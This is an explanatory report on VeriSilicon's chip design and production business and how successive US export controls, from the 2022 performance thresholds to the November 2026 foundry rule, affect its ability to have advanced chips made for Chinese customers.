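# VeriSilicon and US Export Controls on Advanced Chip Manufacturing

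## How VeriSilicon gets chips made for its customers

VeriSilicon Microelectronics (Shanghai) Co., Ltd. is a Chinese company that designs chips for other firms and arranges their manufacture. Its shares have traded since 2020 on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Its Chinese filings use the short names 芯原股份 and 芯原. It owns no chip factory and buys from foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The best known foundries are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and SMIC in mainland China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which advanced chips foundries may make for Chinese customers, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 removed the route that many Chinese designs had used.

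### What the company sells

VeriSilicon's simplest product is a licence to use its circuit designs. Most chip companies license proven blocks of circuitry and build the rest of the chip around them. VeriSilicon owns designs for six kinds of processor, including graphics, video and neural-network processors, and more than 1,700 smaller blocks for jobs such as radio and data connections. The customer pays a fee for the design files and later a royalty on each chip it sells.

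The neural-processor designs, which speed up the arithmetic inside AI models, matter most for export controls. According to VeriSilicon's 2025 annual report (芯原股份, *2025年年度报告*), 91 customers had put them into more than 140 chip models and shipped nearly 200 million chips, for products from watches and televisions to servers. A single core handles 0.5 trillion to 100 trillion operations a second, and several cores together reach 400 trillion. A customer that only licenses a design can order the chips from a manufacturer directly instead of through VeriSilicon.

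Many customers want more than that, and some pay VeriSilicon to design the whole chip. Once the design works, they usually pay it to manage production too. VeriSilicon's revenue in 2025 was 3.152 billion yuan (about US$440 million), split as follows.

| Business line | Revenue (million yuan) | Share of total | Change on 2024 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing production | 1,490 | 47% | +74% | 18% |
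| Chip design | 877 | 28% | +21% | 14% |
| Licence fees | 671 | 21% | +6% | 86% |
| Royalties | 111 | 4% | +8% | 100% |
| Other (rent) | 4 | 0.1% | −18% | – |

Licences and royalties brought in a quarter of the revenue but nearly two thirds of the gross profit. Production supplied most of the growth, but it stops at once if a foundry cannot ship. Production's two largest customers, whom the company does not name, accounted for 60% of production revenue. After spending more than 1.3 billion yuan on research, VeriSilicon made a net loss of 528 million yuan.

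### One order from start to finish

A customer, such as an internet company that wants a chip for its data centres, gives VeriSilicon a list of product requirements. VeriSilicon's engineers turn the list into a specification that covers the chip's functions, speed and architecture, and the licensed blocks it will use. The two sides revise the specification until both approve it. A separate statement of work sets out which tasks VeriSilicon will do.

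Design follows, with joint reviews at agreed milestones. Engineers write the logic, test it in simulation and on prototype hardware, and convert it into a layout, the geometric pattern that the foundry will print on silicon. After a final review, VeriSilicon sends the finished design to the foundry for its first production, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes a small batch of wafers, silicon discs that each carry many copies of the chip. An OSAT, an outside company that packages and tests chips, turns the wafers into samples. Engineers from VeriSilicon and the customer test the samples and sign a confirmation. If the samples fail, the engineers have to find the fault and revise the design.

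The customer orders in volume only after that, normally paying part of the price in advance. VeriSilicon splits the order among the foundry, the OSAT and the shippers, and tracks the work at each plant. In most cases the customer takes over the risk of loss at the factory gate. For some projects the foundry hands the goods straight to the carrier, so the finished product does not have to pass through a VeriSilicon building.

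VeriSilicon signs one contract with the customer and others with the foundry and the OSAT, and it negotiates them separately. In 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked whether VeriSilicon was entitled to book the full price of the chips as revenue or only a commission, given that materials made up 98% of its production costs. The company's reply of 11 July, *关于上海证券交易所《关于芯原微电子（上海）股份有限公司2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函》的回复公告* (2026), is the fullest account of these contracts. In it, VeriSilicon wrote that customers do not see what it pays the foundry, that it bears the risk that customers won't pay, and that it must pay its suppliers whether or not customers have paid.

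VeriSilicon also accepted the main responsibility for quality, delivery and after-sales service. In its contracts with its five largest production customers, it promises chips that meet the specification or the customer's requirements, and it bears the risk until hand-over. Four of the contracts require it to repair or replace faulty chips or credit their cost, and the fifth requires it to help find and fix the cause. VeriSilicon may recover some of the loss from the supplier, because failed batches are tested to determine which of the two was at fault.

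VeriSilicon had an incentive to stress its control in these answers, because Chinese accounting rules let a company book the full price as revenue only if it controls the goods before passing them on. Still, its auditor and its sponsoring broker examined contracts and accepted the accounting treatment. The reply also says that all production revenue in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 came from chips VeriSilicon had worked on as design projects, which means it was not simply forwarding outsiders' finished designs to a foundry.

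It is a little less clear which VeriSilicon company signs the contracts. According to 芯原股份's annual report, the group's foreign entities generally sign with foreign customers and its mainland entities with mainland ones. Yet the Hong Kong subsidiary, whose business is custom chips, had revenue of 1.404 billion yuan in 2025, more than the whole group's 1.025 billion yuan in sales outside mainland China. Some of the subsidiary's revenue must therefore come from mainland customers or other companies in the group. It may buy wafers abroad and resell them within the group, but these figures are not enough to show whether it does.

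The foundry knows less about the chip than the customer or VeriSilicon does. The customer knows the product and who will buy it. VeriSilicon knows the specification, and could hardly write one for a data-centre processor without learning what it was for. The foundry receives a layout and can measure the chip's area and see which process it uses. It relies largely on VeriSilicon to tell it which company is behind the order and what the chip will finally be used for.

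### Which foundries, and how advanced

VeriSilicon's stated policy is to choose a foundry for each project rather than tie itself to one. It weighs process stability, cost and delivery time, consults the customer, and then writes the choice into an annex to the contract. In its reply to the exchange, the company said no customer had imposed a supplier on it.

Unlike VeriSilicon, several rivals work mainly with one foundry. Global Unichip, a Taiwanese design-service firm, has TSMC as its largest shareholder. In the second part of the reply, VeriSilicon argues that firms with a regular foundry usually get better prices. It offers this as one reason why its custom-chip business earned a gross margin of 16.7% in 2025, against an average of 26% at three Taiwanese competitors. It also says that the competitors' figures include some high-margin licensing, that it sometimes prices low to win prestigious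 projects, and that geopolitics gives the Taiwanese firms easier access to well-paying foreign customers. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from VeriSilicon's neutrality among foundries. In return, that neutrality gives the company a wider choice of processes and an alternative when one plant is full.

Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a node and is named in nanometres. Smaller numbers indicate more advanced nodes, though the numbers are now closer to trade names than to measurements. VeriSilicon has taped out chips at 14, 10, 7, 6, 5 and 4 nm, as well as on older processes, and several of its 5 nm designs have reached volume production. Work at 7 nm or below brought in 69% of its design revenue in 2025, though such projects made up 24% of the 104 designs in progress at the end of the year.

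The filings give much less detail about which foundry makes which chips. VeriSilicon's annual report names foundries for some of the processes for which the company has developed its own connection circuits: SMIC at 55, 40 and 28 nm, Samsung at 28, 14, 8 and 4 nm, and TSMC at 12 nm. It names no foundry for the connection circuits at 7, 6 and 5 nm. It also names the American foundry GlobalFoundries for a set of low-power designs at 22 nm. Circuits designed for a foundry's process are evidence of a working relationship, but they do not show that VeriSilicon ordered customers' chips there. The five largest suppliers, which accounted for 68% of the company's purchases, appear only as "supplier one" to "supplier five".

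The second part of VeriSilicon's reply includes a table of advance payments to suppliers. One is an unnamed wafer supplier that has done business with VeriSilicon since 2007. It is very probably TSMC, because its registered capital of 280.5 billion Taiwan dollars matches the authorised capital in TSMC's articles of incorporation. At the end of 2025, VeriSilicon had paid this supplier 63 million yuan in advance. It had paid 311 million yuan in advance to another wafer supplier, which it has used since 2020 and describes only as an unlisted company outside mainland China. That company could be a foundry's subsidiary or a sales agent, but the table doesn't show which.

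### How US law reaches a foundry abroad

US export controls can apply to a chip even if the foundry that makes it is outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad. When they cover a foreign-made chip, it is usually because of the foreign direct product rule.

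The rule applies US regulations to a foreign-made chip when two conditions are met. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Chips from advanced foundries in Taiwan and South Korea generally meet this condition because the foundries use machines from American makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The second condition concerns where the chip is going or who is involved in the deal. BIS has written several versions of the rule, each with its own list of products, destinations or companies. When a chip meets both conditions of a version, the foundry may need a BIS licence to ship it, even if the foundry, the designer and the customer are all foreign. A foundry that ignores the rule risks fines and, worse, the loss of the American equipment and servicing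 it relies on.

Whether the foundry needs a licence can depend on the product or on the company. Under product controls, BIS gives controlled goods a classification, such as 3A090 for advanced computing chips, and requires a licence to send them to certain countries or to companies headquartered there. These controls apply even to a Chinese firm with a clean record if its chip is powerful enough, but the same firm can freely order a chip for a smart speaker.

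The Entity List is a BIS list of named organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled items without a licence. For many of them, the requirement covers everything under the US regulations, including everyday parts. However, an ordinary listing does not by itself bring a chip made in Taiwan under US rules. BIS must also extend the foreign direct product rule to the listed company, as it did in 2020 for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip group.

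VeriSilicon says in the legal risks section of its annual report that if the US government listed the company or its mainland Chinese customers, its Cayman and American subsidiaries could no longer sell them products containing technology patented in the United States.

### Ordering on someone else's behalf

An ordinary chip designer such as Nvidia orders chips from TSMC in its own name, so when TSMC checks its customer against the Entity List, it is checking the company that designed the chip and will sell it. VeriSilicon or one of its subsidiaries instead places orders in its own name for other companies. A foundry that checks only its direct customer can therefore miss a listed company that the chips are being made for.

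The legal duty still applies when an order comes through an intermediary. The Entity List requirement covers a listed organisation whether it is the buyer, a go-between, the recipient or the end user. "Knowledge" in the US regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a foundry cannot protect itself by declining to ask who is behind an order. It has to find out, but the design-service firm best placed to tell it earns a margin if the order goes ahead. The later dispute over whether design-service firms gave restricted Chinese chipmakers a way into TSMC arose from this problem.

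VeriSilicon is better placed to know its customers than a trading company would be. It helps write the specification and, by its own account, chooses the foundry, sets the price and is responsible for the result, so it would be hard for it to claim that it had merely passed an order along. It is harder to establish what VeriSilicon does with that knowledge, because its reply to the exchange concerned accounting and does not describe how it screens customers for export-control purposes or what it tells foundries about them. The reply does describe customer ratings, in eight grades from R1 to R8, but these measure the risk that a customer will not pay.

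## 2022 to 2024: performance limits, listed chipmakers and the dispute over intermediaries

### The 2022 limits

BIS announced its first limits on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The new classification, 3A090, covered only chips that both scored at least 4,800 for calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Links to volatile memory did not count towards the 600 gigabytes, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Link speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

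The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so a designer could avoid it by staying below one of them. Nvidia kept the peak calculating speed of its AI chips but slowed the links between them, and legally sold these versions in China. Simpson Thacher's memo to Chinese clients, *美国对中国半导体出口管制全面升级* (2023), lists the A800 and H800 among them.

BIS came to believe that chips below the limits could train AI models nearly as well as chips above them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the link-speed test. That change alone would still have let customers get around the controls by buying many smaller chips, each scoring less than 4,800, and running them together. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lowering the limit to 1,600 to prevent this would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued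 data-centre chips that the government did not want to control.

BIS therefore added two more criteria. One is performance density, which is computing power per unit of chip area and a rough guide to how modern a chip is. The other is whether the designer built or marketed the chip for data centres.

### Scoring a chip under the 2023 rule

A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. Its performance density is that score divided by its area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic circuits made with three-dimensional transistors, generally at 16 nm or below, and excludes separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly.

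For a data-centre chip going to China, the 2023 thresholds work as follows.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
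| Anything lower | – | Nothing under 3A090 |

A hypothetical data-centre chip that has an area of 600 mm² and does 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second would score 300 × 8 = 2,400. Its density would be 2,400 ÷ 600 = 4. The 2022 rule would not have restricted it, because its score is half the old limit. Under the 2023 rule, its supplier must notify BIS before shipping it to China. BIS then has 25 days to decide whether the shipment can go ahead without an ordinary licence.

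Small changes to the design can move it to another row. If a better manufacturing process shrinks the same chip to 400 mm², its density rises to 6 and it needs a licence. If the designer instead cuts the speed to 299 trillion operations a second and spreads the circuits over 750 mm², the score is 2,392 and the density just under 3.2, so 3A090 does not apply, but the bigger chip costs more to make. Joining smaller chips together does not avoid the control, because BIS adds up the scores of chips on a shared circuit board. Two of the original 600 mm² chips on one board would score 4,800.

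A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside 3A090 if its total processing performance is below 4,800, and needs only advance notice above that.

VeriSilicon's own processor designs fall on both sides of these limits. The company rates its largest neural-processor configuration at 400 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, the score is 3,200. A data-centre chip with that score would avoid control only if its logic covered more than 2,000 mm², over twice the area that current equipment can print in one piece. At the low end of the range, a core that does half a trillion 8-bit operations a second would score 4.

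### Orders from a Chinese headquarters

The 2022 limits applied to chips going to China or Macau. Since November 2023, a chip in the licence rows of the table has also needed a licence to go anywhere else if a company headquartered in China is a party to the deal, whether as buyer or intermediary. VeriSilicon is based in Shanghai, so if it ordered such a chip for a customer in Germany, the foundry would need a licence. Ordering through the Hong Kong subsidiary would not change this, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS decides applications for destinations like Germany case by case instead of presuming refusal.

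Another control applies earlier, at tape-out. A company headquartered in China needs a licence to send the layout of a controlled chip to a foundry in any country if it used American software to design the chip. CSET describes this as a way to make foundries more careful. If TSMC accepts a file that the designer had no licence to send, and makes the chip, it may become party to the designer's violation.

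A foundry cannot determine from the layout how many operations the finished chip will perform. CSET wrote in 2023 that foundries had no technology for screening design files against the thresholds and relied mainly on what their customers told them. Packaging makes the problem harder because a foundry may make a modest piece of silicon without knowing that an OSAT will combine it with others into one much more powerful processor. BIS did give foundries one warning sign. They must investigate further if a product will have both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM.

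### Which chipmakers are on the Entity List

A listing can restrict even chips that fall below the performance limits. In October 2022 BIS created a stricter kind of listing, marked "footnote 4" in the Entity List, which extends the foreign direct product rule to the listed organisation (BIS, 2022). BIS first applied it to 28 organisations already on the list, including Changsha Jingjia Microelectronics, which designs graphics processors. A foundry that uses the specified US technology needs a licence for any chip, however slow, that it knows a footnote 4 company will buy, receive or use. The 25-day notice procedure cannot replace that licence.

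On 17 October 2023 BIS listed Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese designers of AI processors. The two companies and their subsidiaries made up 13 entries, all with footnote 4, and the listings took effect immediately. On 15 January 2025 BIS added 16 entries, including Sophgo, a Beijing chip designer.

Miao Tianyi, an investor interviewed in *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, said that Huawei and Cambricon were also on the list, while the competing Chinese AI chipmakers Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame were not. He said the listed companies now depend mostly on factories in mainland China, while the unlisted ones had kept the option of using TSMC and other foreign foundries for their advanced chips.

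A listed chipmaker cannot avoid the restrictions by having a design-service firm place the order. In its 2023 rule, BIS answered companies' questions about what counts as being a party to a transaction. A footnote 4 company is a party if the goods will end up with it, even if others do the buying and selling. Owning shares in the buyer does not necessarily make it a party on that basis alone. TSMC would therefore need a licence to make even a slow chip that VeriSilicon had ordered for Biren, and BIS would in principle refuse it. Biren told 财经杂志 that it has bought nothing covered by the US regulations since its listing, and that it has switched to domestic suppliers or developed replacements itself.

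VeriSilicon itself was apparently not on the Entity List in the first half of 2026. Its 2025 annual report, published in that period, treats a listing as something that might happen. This evidence is indirect, and only the current official list can confirm the company's status in December 2026.

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the list's restrictions to foreign affiliates at least 50% owned by listed companies, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains. A design-service firm would have to find out who owns its customers, because the rule could restrict a subsidiary that wasn't itself on the list. BIS suspended the rule that November, after a trade deal between the United States and China.

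According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the suspension would end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. It is unclear whether the rule is now back in force. PRIA's web page *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* links to a 2026 government notice about extending a suspension, but that notice may concern a different rule.

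### The Sophgo chip in a Huawei processor

Sophgo was listed after TSMC learned in October 2024 that a chip it had made for Sophgo was inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo over the discovery, Taiwan News reported. Huawei had been under an extended foreign direct product rule since 2020, so TSMC could not have made the chip for Huawei without a licence. Sophgo denies having had any business with Huawei and, if that is true, somebody else must have passed the chip on.

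BIS responded publicly in January 2025 by putting Sophgo on the Entity List. It described the company as acting at Beijing's behest to advance China's chip production. BIS also announced the foundry due-diligence rule in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025). The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled until somebody shows otherwise. Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said the government was holding foundries accountable for checking that their chips did not reach restricted companies.

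Sophgo designs its own chips and is not an agent of VeriSilicon. Neither BIS's announcement nor the Taiwan News report connects the two companies.

### Do design-service firms hide the final user?

Critics of the old system saw the Huawei discovery as confirmation of a weakness they had long suspected. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary design firms to get around the controls. One of its two authors, Fang-Wei Lin, is a former TSMC lawyer. According to the paper, a customer can deceive a foundry by understating what its chip can do, which foundries found hard to detect, or an unlisted company can order chips and pass them to a listed one.

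As a former TSMC lawyer, Lin is well placed to know what a foundry could check, but might also be inclined to stress how hard the checking was. The Sophgo case supports the paper's claim that chips ordered by an unlisted company can end up in a listed company's product. It is weaker evidence against design-service firms, because TSMC's customer was a chip designer. TSMC knew who had ordered the chip but not where it would end up. A design-service firm adds another company between the foundry and the user, so the foundry has to trust one more company's statement.

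In the firms' defence, they know the chip far better than the foundry does, so a customer would struggle to convince VeriSilicon's engineers that a powerful data-centre processor was a slow one. CSET also points out that if one engineer learns of a violation, US regulators treat the whole firm as knowing about it.

This is a good answer to the first kind of deception but a weaker one to the second. Engineers might notice that a design closely resembled a known Huawei product, but the design of a general-purpose AI chip does not reveal that the customer plans to resell it. Once VeriSilicon has handed the chips over, it depends on the customer's account of where they go. A firm can ask for that account before accepting the project and turn the customer away if the answers are poor, but it then loses the design fee and any production orders that might have followed.

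Defenders can add that most of these firms' work is lawful. Most of VeriSilicon's design projects use processes older than 7 nm, although the projects at 7 nm and newer, which are the most closely watched, bring in most of the design revenue. Using an advanced process doesn't prove anything improper either, because a 5 nm chip can still be well below the AI thresholds.

Alchip, a Taiwanese design-service firm and rival of VeriSilicon, designed chips for Phytium, a Chinese processor developer, and ordered them from TSMC. Phytium accounted for 39% of Alchip's revenue. In April 2021 BIS put Phytium and six other Chinese organisations on the Entity List for supporting China's military or weapons programmes. Alchip and TSMC then suspended new orders from Phytium.

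Both sides can cite this case. Until Phytium was listed, Alchip, a design-service firm, had been getting advanced chips made for a company that the United States then accused of supporting the Chinese military. But Alchip had not hidden Phytium, and it gave up this very large customer when the US government acted. It did so more than a year before BIS created footnote 4, when a listing did not by itself bring chips made in Taiwan under US rules. However, a customer on a public list is easy to identify, so Alchip's decision is little evidence of whether such a firm would detect a front company.

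VeriSilicon told the Shanghai exchange in a July 2026 reply that its production business handled only chips from its own design projects. The statement covers all production revenue in 2025 and another 467 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. It bears directly on the dispute because, if it is accurate, VeriSilicon took no simple pass-through orders in that period and had the chance to learn what each chip could do.

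The statement does not establish who ended up using the chips. A restricted company could still have used a front company to commission a genuine design project. VeriSilicon does not name its five largest production customers, which accounted for 79% of production revenue in 2025, so outsiders cannot check where their chips went. It also did not say how much of each design was its own work, and a "design service project" might mean anything from designing a whole chip to doing only the final layout. The exchange asked only about those five quarters, so the answer does not cover 2022 to 2024, when the Sophgo chip reached Huawei.

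None of this is evidence that VeriSilicon supplied a restricted chipmaker. BIS's January 2025 announcement, the CSIS paper and the Taiwan News report on Sophgo contain no allegation against the company, and its reply to the exchange does not mention one.

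## January 2025 to November 2026: from checking transistor counts to requiring licences

### Why BIS turned to transistor counts

During 2024 BIS concluded that the warning sign it had given foundries in 2023 was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors also exceeded the 3A090 limits, and contracts could prevent a foundry from even examining the design file. BIS gave these reasons in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the official text of the foundry due-diligence rule. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

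BIS responded by basing its rule on facts that factories can check. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can learn from the OSAT how many transistors are in the finished package. The rule covers logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below, and any made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. A foundry or OSAT that ships such a chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090 and was designed or marketed for data centres.

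The data-centre part of the presumption removes the exemption that normally covers phone and car chips, which is why ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* calls the presumption "a big deal". Until someone rebuts it, the foundry needs the same licence for a car chip as for an AI processor.

BIS accepted two kinds of rebuttal. One depended on who had designed the chip, the other on how many transistors it had.

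### Approved and authorized designers

An approved IC designer is a company that US agencies have vetted and put on a public list. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Tesla and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek. VeriSilicon's Taiwanese rivals Alchip and Global Unichip were not on it. Applicants must have designed chips or have credible plans to do so. A committee of US agencies then considers their export-control record, their ability to prevent diversion, their business relationships and the export controls of their home country.

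An authorized IC designer doesn't need that vetting. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in BIS's group A:1 or A:5, most of which are US allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a vetting form, with questions such as whether anybody seems to be overpaying or whether the final destination is a freight company.

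BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer was to have this status only if it had applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. Shortly before that date, BIS postponed the change to 31 December 2026 in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications.

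VeriSilicon could not qualify for either status because its headquarters are in Shanghai. BIS explained that Chinese companies might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information to obtain restricted chips. The bar applies even if a company has a clean compliance record or orders through a foreign subsidiary.

### The transistor-count route

Until November 2026, a Chinese designer could still rebut the presumption by having a trusted factory package the chip. This could be the foundry itself, at a site outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved OSATs. The approved list includes specialists such as ASE and Amkor as well as TSMC and Samsung, but no company headquartered in mainland China. The packager then had to confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

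For chips without HBM, BIS planned to raise the limit to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion for shipments in 2029 or later. Its explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028.

The count is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process can fit 32 million, a 250 mm² chip counts as 8 billion transistors, even if the designer left part of it empty. This is less accurate than a true count, but the foundry can work it out without trusting the customer.

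A low transistor count let the foundry accept the customer's own performance figures and ship without a licence, but it did not exempt a chip that actually exceeded the 2023 performance thresholds. BIS thought a chip below the limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI processor. That seems reasonable for a single package, but a customer could still split a large processor among several packages, each below the limit.

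### Doubts about enforcement

The legal basis of the rule became harder to follow within months. The rule relied on a licence requirement that BIS had rewritten in the AI Diffusion Rule, its January 2025 plan to license AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that plan, leaving companies unsure which of the older requirements still applied.

A year later, BIS issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains.

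In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce the due-diligence rule, to make sure that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers" (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). This suggests that at least one legislator thought enforcement was weak, but it is not evidence that any particular foundry had skipped its checks.

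### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed a new rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Most of the rule concerns Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only that subject and does not mention foundries.

In the summary of the official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS wrote that the foundry change reduces the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. The stated purpose was to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

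The change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where they or their ultimate parents are based, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the South Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) reports that the transistor-count route is closed whether the foundry or an approved OSAT does the packaging. The closure applies to designers from China, Russia and other countries in three BIS groups, and to those from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

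According to 이, the aim was to stop Chinese-funded front companies in South-east Asia from splitting AI chips into parts below the limit and ordering them from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. The closure is much broader, since a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners also loses the route, although it can still seek approved status.

### What remains open to a Chinese designer

Press accounts differ on which options remain. 이 writes that only the route for approved and authorized designers is left. That is true of the rule in general, but companies headquartered in China were already excluded from that route. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, says that foundries need export licences for the affected chips "unless an exception applies".

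VeriSilicon cannot use the licence exception that BIS kept for companies that develop or manufacture advanced chips, because BIS described it in January 2025 as closed to firms with headquarters or ultimate parents in China. The November rule's 30-day grace period covers only certain shipments already on their way.

A foundry can still apply for a licence, but its chances depend on the chip. BIS relaxed its usual policy of refusal in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and now considers case by case some chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. These chips must already be on sale in the United States, which would rarely be true of a chip that VeriSilicon designs for one Chinese customer. It is unclear how BIS will treat applications for ordinary chips that need a licence only because of the presumption.

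The other possibility is a formal classification, or CCATS, in which BIS examines a product's technical details and decides which control applies. Two Chinese chip designers, ASR Microelectronics and Rockchip, have said that the new rule does not affect chips that have already been classified or licensed. Their claim about licences is well supported, because the rule requires a valid licence.

Their position on classification is plausible but less certain. If BIS has decided that a chip falls outside 3A090, it would be odd to make a foundry presume the opposite. However, BIS's January 2025 explanation did not list formal classification among the ways to rebut the presumption, and its summary of the November rule doesn't mention it either. Both companies also had an incentive to reassure investors. A cautious foundry might therefore ask BIS for written confirmation before resuming production.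 Even a favourable classification would cover only the product BIS had examined, and would not help a customer on the Entity List.

BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still clarify the point, but the rule applies in the meantime.

### Three orders under both rules

Suppose VeriSilicon designs three chips for Chinese customers who are not on the Entity List and orders them from TSMC. BIS has not formally classified any of the chips.

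| Invented order | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm car chip, 8 billion transistors | No licence if TSMC or an approved OSAT packages it and confirms the count | Licence needed |
| 5 nm chip, 28 billion transistors, no HBM | No licence on the same condition | Licence needed |
| 7 nm AI chip, 50 billion transistors, HBM | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The car chip falls under the rule only because of its manufacturing process. Under the January rule, its low transistor count meant that TSMC didn't need a licence as long as the packaging took place at an accepted plant. TSMC would have needed one if the customer had insisted on a mainland Chinese OSAT. Now TSMC needs a licence wherever the chip is packaged. A formal classification, if foundries accept it, would be most useful for a chip like this, whose real performance may be far below the limits. VeriSilicon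 could also redesign it for an ordinary 28 nm process, which the presumption does not cover, but the chip would be larger and use more power.

The 5 nm chip has 28 billion transistors, close to the old limit. With 32 billion, it would have needed a licence in 2026 but not in 2027, when the limit for chips without HBM was due to rise to 35 billion. Chinese designers lost the higher limit six weeks before it would have taken effect.

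The November rule changed nothing for the AI chip, which was already 20 billion transistors over the limit. The chip would have fallen just short of the 2023 warning sign, which applied only to chips with more than 50 billion transistors.

If an authorized Taiwanese firm had designed the chips, TSMC would not have to presume that any of them was controlled, and the car chip could go ahead without a licence. The AI chip would still need a licence for a Chinese customer if its actual performance put it in the licence rows of the 2023 thresholds.

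### Who is the designer?

These examples assume that VeriSilicon counts as the designer. Which company counts as the designer usually makes no difference when the customer is Chinese, because VeriSilicon is Chinese too. But it could matter if a German company hired VeriSilicon to design a chip and order it from TSMC. TSMC would need a licence if VeriSilicon counted as the designer, because the transistor-count route would be unavailable. If the German company counted as the designer, it might qualify as authorized, and TSMC could then ship an ordinary chip without a licence.

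BIS added five definitions to its regulations in January 2025 but did not define "designer". Its reasoning suggests that VeriSilicon would count as the designer, at least where it did most of the engineering. BIS limited approved status to companies with experience of the work, or credible plans to do it, because others cannot vouch for the performance of chips they have not designed, packaged or tested. A customer that supplied only a list of requirements could not vouch for the chip's performance either. BIS's concern about political pressure also applies to the company that gives the foundry technical information, which here would be VeriSilicon.

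The German company would have a better argument if its own engineers had written the logic and VeriSilicon had only turned it into a layout. Using one licensed VeriSilicon circuit would probably not make VeriSilicon the designer of the whole chip. BIS has given no percentage or other test for projects in which both companies did substantial work.

The same uncertainty could help a Chinese customer that hires an authorized Taiwanese design-service firm instead of VeriSilicon. If that firm counts as the designer, the presumption no longer applies, even though the chip is for a Chinese company. Critics of design-service firms complain about this weakness. BIS has repeatedly warned about intermediaries, so a foundry that checked only the name on the order would be taking a risk.

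### How foundries and China responded

TSMC does not appear to be taking that risk. According to two people cited by The Straits Times, it ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. It told staff to look more closely at where customers operate, who owns them, who packages their chips and how the goods travel. The checks also cover orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. A German customer of VeriSilicon could therefore face questions even if it had a good claim to be the designer.

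TSMC's guidance also seems stricter than the presumption requires. It generally limits Chinese designers to 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover an ordinary 28 nm chip, with or without HBM. TSMC may want a wide safety margin after one of its chips for Sophgo was found in a Huawei processor. Publicly, TSMC has said only that it is aware of the new regulations and will comply with them as applicable.

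The Financial Times reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. It is unclear how much of Samsung's business this involves. Other South Korean companies also have a stake, since six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, and there is reportedly concern that they will lose work.

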